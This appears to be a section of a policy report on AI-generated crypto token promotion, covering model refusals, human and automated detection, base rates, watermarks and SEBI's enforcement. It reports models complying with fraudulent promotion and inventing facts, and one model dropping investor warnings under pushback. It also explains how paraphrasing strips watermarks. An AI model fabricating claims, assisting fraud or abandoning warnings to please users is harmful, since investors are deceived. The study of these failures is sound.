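There is little evidence on tokens themselves. *HarmProfile* (2026) includes one answer in which a DeepSeek model complied with an openly dishonest request to promote a new token and invented details of its supply and program. This single example shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examined cybercrime forums, found that some users were experimenting with models to produce logos and marketing copy for crypto projects.

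Older tests found few refusals. *PsyScam* (2025) reported that, of the models it tested, only OpenAI's newest reasoning models at the time consistently refused to write scam messages. In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), 16 models ran frauds on a simulated social network, and 15 of them rarely refused. The results for Grok and Opus suggest that newer models may behave differently.

Better refusals would help when a request reveals the fraud. They would do little about Nodewright's false claim, because an issuer with one server can send the same request as an honest company with 4,000 computers, and the model can't inspect either network. But a model could decline to supply figures that the user hasn't given it, which would prevent some of the falsehoods that careless operators publish without reading.

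### Whether readers notice

Ordinary readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated news from six models as no more likely to be machine-made than news by people. Text from small models that anyone can download was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o. Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately, but accuracy declined after about 30 items, apparently from fatigue. Someone scrolling through crypto posts can easily see 30 in one sitting.

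People detect machine-written text much better when they have experience with language models. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), participants judged sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-written. Non-experts did about as well as chance, while five people who often used language models for writing were highly accurate.

Scientific training is a weaker defence against AI-generated text. *Phantom Evidence* cites an early test in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. That result is now dated, and later models write better.

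All these studies were about who or what wrote a text. No published experiment appears to have compared how well engineers and ordinary investors judge whether a machine-written claim about a token is true. Engineers would probably do better only on claims they can check without the issuer's records.

### Models as financial advisers

Buyers could also ask a chatbot about a token before paying for it. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, presented twelve investments to seven models and 1,201 people, who acted as advisers to an investor. The table shows how often they endorsed each kind:

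| Investment | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as an index fund | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Medium risk, such as a high-yield bond fund | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Fraudulent | 0% | 13–14% |

The models' perfect score on frauds doesn't by itself show that they can recognise fraud, because they endorsed almost nothing in the other rows either. They did, however, give much stronger warnings about the frauds than about the other investments. More than three-quarters of the human advisers scored high on financial literacy, so basic financial knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will spot a fraud.

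The frauds had clear warning signs, such as impossible returns, and the chatbots generally gave weaker warnings when the signs were subtler. A Nodewright post that promises no return and mentions only computers would be harder to judge. But a cautious chatbot might still protect the buyer by advising against any small new token, whether or not the claims about it are true.

How well a model's warnings protect a buyer depends on both the model and the buyer. GPT-4o mini, an older model, largely dropped its warnings when an enthusiastic investor pushed back, while the Claude and Gemini models in the test made theirs slightly stronger. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports that investors don't necessarily recognise good advice, and may trust an AI adviser with an appealing personality even if it gives worse advice.

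### Software that looks for false claims

Platforms would need software that can judge posts without a buyer asking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, altered paragraphs of financial news and asked models to identify the false versions without looking anything up. The models had difficulty because a plausible false number looks much like a true one.

Specialised training can produce far higher scores. *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to judge financial claims without outside sources. The entry was right 95.4% of the time on the public test set and 96.3% on the private one. *MFMDQwen* (2026) presents another specialised model, which came first on six of nine sets of financial misinformation in several languages.

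These scores may not hold for live posts. A program that can't look anything up must rely on wording and internal consistency, so it may learn how false examples in the training data tend to read. A claim such as "Nodewright trains its models across 4,000 computers" would read the same whether it was true or false.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that kept its accuracy on live posts would produce mostly false alarms if unlawful posts were rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of unlawful posts and 95% of lawful ones, and a platform runs it on 10,000 crypto posts, of which one in a hundred is unlawful:

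1. Of the 100 unlawful posts, the detector flags 95 and misses 5.
2. Of the 9,900 lawful posts, it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495.
3. It therefore flags 590 posts, and only 95 of them (16%) are unlawful.

The result depends on how common unlawful posts are and on the false positive rate, the share of lawful posts that the detector wrongly flags. In each row below, the detector still catches 95% of unlawful posts:

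| Unlawful posts | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 | About 10 | About 90% |

The first row shows why a detector can perform very well on a test set in which half the claims are false, then poorly on a real platform. Nobody knows which row describes crypto posts. The Adclear audit found that 89% of popular posts broke British rules, mostly by omitting warnings or notices, but false technical claims may be much rarer.

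A detector with 495 false alarms is still useful if people check its results. At five minutes a post, reviewers would need about 49 hours to check the 590 flagged posts, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. Removing flagged posts automatically is dangerous because it would take down about five lawful posts for every unlawful one.

Simple keyword filters can greatly overcount crypto posts. *Agents in the Wild* found 76,359 posts with crypto keywords on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, but this total was inflated because one keyword, "MOLT", is part of the network's name. "MOLT" appeared in 44,094 of the posts.

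### Detecting machine authorship

The best detectors of AI-written text now rarely flag human writing as AI-written. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages used as human-written controls.

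The detectors miss a lot of machine-written text in return. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model. The newer version of Pangram caught about 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, which they set to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. One trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, apparently because the new model tended to use different words. They then ran 23 detectors together, one for each model version. These caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes.

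Text written partly by a person and partly by a model is even harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled them as AI-written. But the false positive rate of one, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident results. A model's draft that a promoter edited by hand would often get one of these results.

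### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. It is one way to provide the machine-readable marks that European law now requires. In a common design, the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" words and others before it chooses each word, and it slightly favours the green ones. A detector with the key counts the green words to check for the watermark.

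If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of *n* words should contain about *n*/2 green words, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. A 200-word text should therefore have about 100, give or take 7, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for 130. But a 30-word post with 20 green words is weak evidence of a watermark, because about one in 20 unmarked posts of that length would have at least that many. Many posts on X are too short for this kind of test.

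Paraphrasing AI-generated text removes much of its watermark, because it replaces the words that carry it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark on text from two models and had a third model paraphrase the text. The detection rate fell to 34.9% for one model's text and 57.0% for the other's, while the false positive rate stayed at or below 1.1%.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports worse results for three other watermarking methods. Paraphrasing removed two of the watermarks from every text in which the detector had first found them, and removed the third, a research version of Google's SynthID, from 58 of 59. The detector for this version also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. *VOW* (2026) likewise limits its watermark's use as evidence to text that remains relatively intact.

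Promoters already have a reason to reword generated text, since varied posts are harder to filter. They can also run a downloadable model that doesn't add a watermark. A watermark is therefore most likely to catch someone who posts a chatbot's answer unchanged.

### What the law needs to know

Authorship detectors test whether AI wrote a text, but most of the law on token promotion doesn't depend on that. Fraud law depends on whether a claim is false or misleading, and often on what the speaker knew. The rules on touting depend on payment. Even a perfect authorship detector will miss the false claim about 4,000 computers if Nodewright's issuer types it by hand, and it will flag a volunteer's accurate report on last month's training run if a chatbot tidied it up.

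Whether a machine wrote a text matters directly under a few rules, such as the European labelling duty and X's rules for automated accounts. It can also give investigators a lead, since one person may be running fifty seemingly unrelated accounts that all post machine-written praise of Nodewright. But millions of people use the same few models, so payment records and chat logs would be much stronger evidence.

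Regulators can enforce some rules without either kind of detection. Where only registered people may give investment advice, as in India, a regulator can check the speaker's name against a register. Software can help by finding advice in posts, including videos and posts in many languages, without judging whether a technical claim is true.

### India's monitoring software

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has reported some of the largest removal figures. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in March 2026 that it had removed more than 120,000 pieces of content that broke its rules. The Free Press Journal credited an AI tool in its headline, *Sudarshan AI Tool Enabled SEBI To Remove 1.2 Lakh Misleading Finfluencer Posts* (2026), but Pandey's quoted words about the removals don't mention the tool (1.2 lakh is 120,000).

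Other official statements contradict the headline. A reply reproduced by TaxGuru says SEBI is "currently not using any AI tools" to track misleading content about securities. Angel One's *SEBI Flags 1.33 Lakh Misleading Social Media Posts on Securities* attributes the same position to the ministry and puts the number of flagged posts at 133,000. Both accounts are undated. The higher total suggests the denial came after Pandey's statement, but flagged posts may not be the same as removed posts.

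SEBI has also removed posts in bulk without crediting AI. By March 2025 it had worked with social media companies to take down more than 70,000 accounts and posts in about six months, according to Moneylife's *SEBI Removed 70,000 Fraud Investment Handles and Deceptive Posts since October* (2025). If the later figure is a running total, more than half of it comes from those six months.

SEBI doesn't appear to have published an error rate, so its totals don't show how many removals were correct or how many unlawful posts it missed. It could estimate the share of removals that were correct to within about five percentage points by having independent reviewers check 400 chosen at random. Estimating the misses would take far more work. In the example of 10,000 posts, only 5 of the 9,410 posts that the detector passed were unlawful, so a random sample of 400 passed posts would probably include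 none of those 5.
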